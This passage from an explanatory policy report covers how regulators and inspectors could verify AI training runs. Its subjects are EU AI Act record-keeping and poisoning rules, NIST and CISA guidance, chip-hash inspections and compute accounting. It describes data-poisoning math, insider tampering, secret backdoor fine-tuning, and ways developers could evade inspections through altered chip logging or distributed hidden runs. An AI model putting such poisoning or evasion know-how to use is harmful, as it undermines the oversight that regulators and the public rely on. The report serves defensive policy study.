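A provider that gives a false description still risks a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests. It can also demand access to a model and its source code. But if the provider kept no tamper-evident record, the Commission may have little to check the description against.

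Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model and protect this documentation from "unintended alterations", which may not cover deliberate ones. For the most powerful models, the code also includes measures against insiders, such as checking training data for signs of tampering. Signatories report to the AI Office on what they have done, but the code doesn't require them to let anyone recompute an update.

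According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only harmonised standards can create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act, so signing the code doesn't create one. Harmonised standards are technical standards written at the Commission's request, and by October 2026 it had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### Logs and poisoning in high-risk systems

The documentation for a high-risk system is more detailed. The European Commission's *Recital 71* mentions the algorithms, the data, and the training, testing and validation processes. The Commission's *Annex IV* starts with the version of the system, its relation to earlier versions, and the versions of relevant software and firmware. It also requires the people responsible to date and sign test reports, but not training records.

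Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The purposes quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* mainly concern a system in use rather than its training. They include spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and helping customers monitor its operation.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a practical guide, reads the article more broadly. It recommends giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier so that the provider can reconstruct how it made a model. The guide also acknowledges that the Act doesn't specify which data to log. Identifiers make records easier to find, but a false record can have one too.

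The EU AI Act's rule on poisoning, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers training data and "pre-trained components used in training". Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". Compliance depends on having suitable defences, so a provider could comply and still have a run poisoned, or breach the rule without being attacked.

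Suitable defences may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. Starting from the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, they calculate that an attacker would need to plant about 287 million poisoned tokens, only 0.00029% of the data, to get enough past the filter.

Article 15 is also weak on insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that doesn't easily fit an engineer with permission to edit the training code, and fits the provider itself even less. The sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat this limit, so a regulator could read it as covering insiders too.

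Article 15 also doesn't clearly cover a faulty chip that silently corrupts an update during training. It deals with errors and faults in a separate paragraph about the system and the environment in which it operates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that robustness researchers consider accidents as well as attacks, and changes to the training data as well as to a model's inputs.

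The 2026 amendment also lets some products satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity rules by meeting the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those rules, so the evidence may again be a signed statement. Smaller companies can use a simplified documentation form. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

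Standards could eventually define what counts as a suitable defence against poisoning. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### American guidance and the 2026 accord

American guidance is more specific about hashes and signatures, but developers don't have to follow it. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It recommends that developers:

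- check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training
- track where the data came from and note which data has no known source
- protect the data and weights from unauthorized changes
- provide hashes or signatures so that users can check a released model.

A developer could follow NIST's advice on provenance by providing a signed description. A hash of the released model is stronger evidence, but only about the finished file. NIST also recommends protecting the development environment, which makes tampering harder but doesn't prove that none took place.

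*AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends hashing data in storage and in transit, signing each revision of a dataset, and keeping its history in a signed log that accepts only additions. If the data team changed the toy run's 6 to a 5, the log would show who signed the new version.

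This is evidence about the dataset, but it doesn't cover the training itself. A trainer could follow all the advice and then train the model on a different batch. The agencies also suggest that buyers of datasets and models ask suppliers to certify that these contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate is a signed description that covers only problems somebody has already found.

The newest American commitments concern companies' internal controls. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The accord is voluntary. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards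 for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor of internal controls might check that two engineers approve every change to the training code, for example by comparing the approvals with the code's history. This would help against a single saboteur, but it doesn't require the auditor to repeat any training updates. Until the standards appear, it is unclear whether auditors will also have to examine evidence of what the machines computed.

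### Shavit's inspections

Two rival countries that agreed to limit AI training would be unlikely to accept each other's signed descriptions. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system of inspections for this situation:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. From time to time, each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of it where the owner can't change it.
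3. For every training run, the developer keeps a history that includes the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a declared history that leads to them.
5. The inspectors check that the history is genuine, for example by repeating parts of the training, and that the run obeyed the rules.

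Suppose a developer has declared only the toy run, in which the weight is 0, 2, 2 and finally 4. If a chip holds the hash of 2, the developer can point to the first update as its source. If the chip holds the hash of 7, it matches no weight in the declared run, so the developer has either hidden a run or given a false history.

Inspectors can check a small random sample of chips if the secret run is large. Suppose a developer in a country with a million chips uses 10,000 for a secret run, and each of them logs at least one snapshot. Inspecting 299 chips then gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000. If the secret run uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors need to examine 2,995 for the same chance.

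Shavit's proposal works only if the chip's owner cannot alter its logging software. Otherwise the owner could run a secret job while the chip stores hashes from a declared one. The proposal also needs a reliable way to tell a real training history from an invented one. Shavit later worked on this with Choi and Duvenaud, and their memorization checks catch large omissions but can miss small additions.

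### Why a perfect record isn't enough

A company could prove that a harmless run was correct while training a forbidden model on other machines. An agreement that limits training therefore needs completeness, meaning evidence that no undeclared run took place. The snapshots address this need, which a record of one run can't meet.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to get this evidence called compute accounting. A data centre registers what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of this as they can, and the owner shows that too little time remains for a violation:

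unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unverified. Suppose the agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations, the size above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 6.9 million hours for such a run, so the unverified chip-hours would be enough for only about a twentieth of it.

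However, twenty data centres with the same amount of unexplained time could together carry out the forbidden run within the month. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of distributed training and think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. They also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips.

The same accounting is much weaker evidence against small runs. The 360,000 hours would be enough for about ten runs like Open-1B's, and a secret fine-tuning run that adds a backdoor could use far fewer. Inspectors who want to rule that out have to account for nearly every chip-hour or show that the released model came from a declared run.

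### How ready are the methods?

Scher and Thiergart consider agreements between states that may try hard to cheat. Their assessments vary widely between methods:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately if countries allow access |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
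| A tamper-resistant processor that monitors each AI chip | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Chips that report their own location | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Recognizing training from power use | Probably difficult against a state that disguises it |
| Running evaluations in trusted execution environments | Simple versions soon, but current chips may not withstand states |

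The second method would put, for example, 128 chips in a group with fast connections inside it and very slow ones to the outside. The group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange gradients quickly enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but they wouldn't need access to the code.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the mechanisms need years of research, but physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their caution about trusted execution environments looks justified after the attacks on attestation keys in 2025. They are optimistic about inspections, but they assume strong political support for an agreement, and countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable data centres.

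They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which can reveal what technical checks miss, such as a secret run in a building that isn't on the inspectors' list.

### What Banerjee and Aarne recommend

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government, aimed at protecting AI systems from tampering by spies and insiders:

- **Test attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms, given access to a copy of the training setup, would try to poison a model. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.
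- **Voluntary NIST standards.** These would have three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.
- **A centre for sharing information.** Developers, data centre operators and security agencies would warn one another about attacks. Companies would need explicit protection from antitrust law, because existing exemptions may not cover information about data poisoning.
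- **Research programmes.** Government research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

The case for test attacks is based partly on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure. Unlike a review of a developer's documents, a similar exercise could show whether the developer would notice a swapped batch or an edited checkpoint.

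None of the recommendations would require a developer to prove that a particular run was faithful. Banerjee and Aarne consider verification during training an open research problem, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. They call for more work on runs that auditors can repeat exactly.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these controls slow research, imposing "significant productivity taxes". For example, they suggest dividing work on data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. But they warn that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who know how everything fits together.

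This objection is strong against requiring exact repetition on any hardware, since ordinary PyTorch was more than five times as fast as the software that trained Open-1B. Hashes and signed records added less than 1% to the running time in Xia and colleagues' tests, so the objection is weak against them. Requiring a second person to approve changes takes staff time that none of these tests measured, and a company racing its competitors may resent even short delays.

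Controls can also expose secrets, because an auditor who repeats training updates usually needs the data, code and weights, and any of these could leak. Details of the data filters would help an attacker write poisoned data that gets past them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes this conflict between regulators' demands for openness and companies' wish for privacy, and proposes cryptographic proofs as a solution. But it notes that zero-knowledge proofs have no widely adopted standard, so a regulator can't simply tell developers to follow one.

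A domestic regulator can reduce the risk of leaks by sending auditors to the developer's premises and punishing any who leak. This is harder between rival states, because an inspector may also be a spy and his government may not punish him. Scher and Thiergart therefore want calculations to be repeated in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. They include such a data centre among the technologies that countries need to start developing early.
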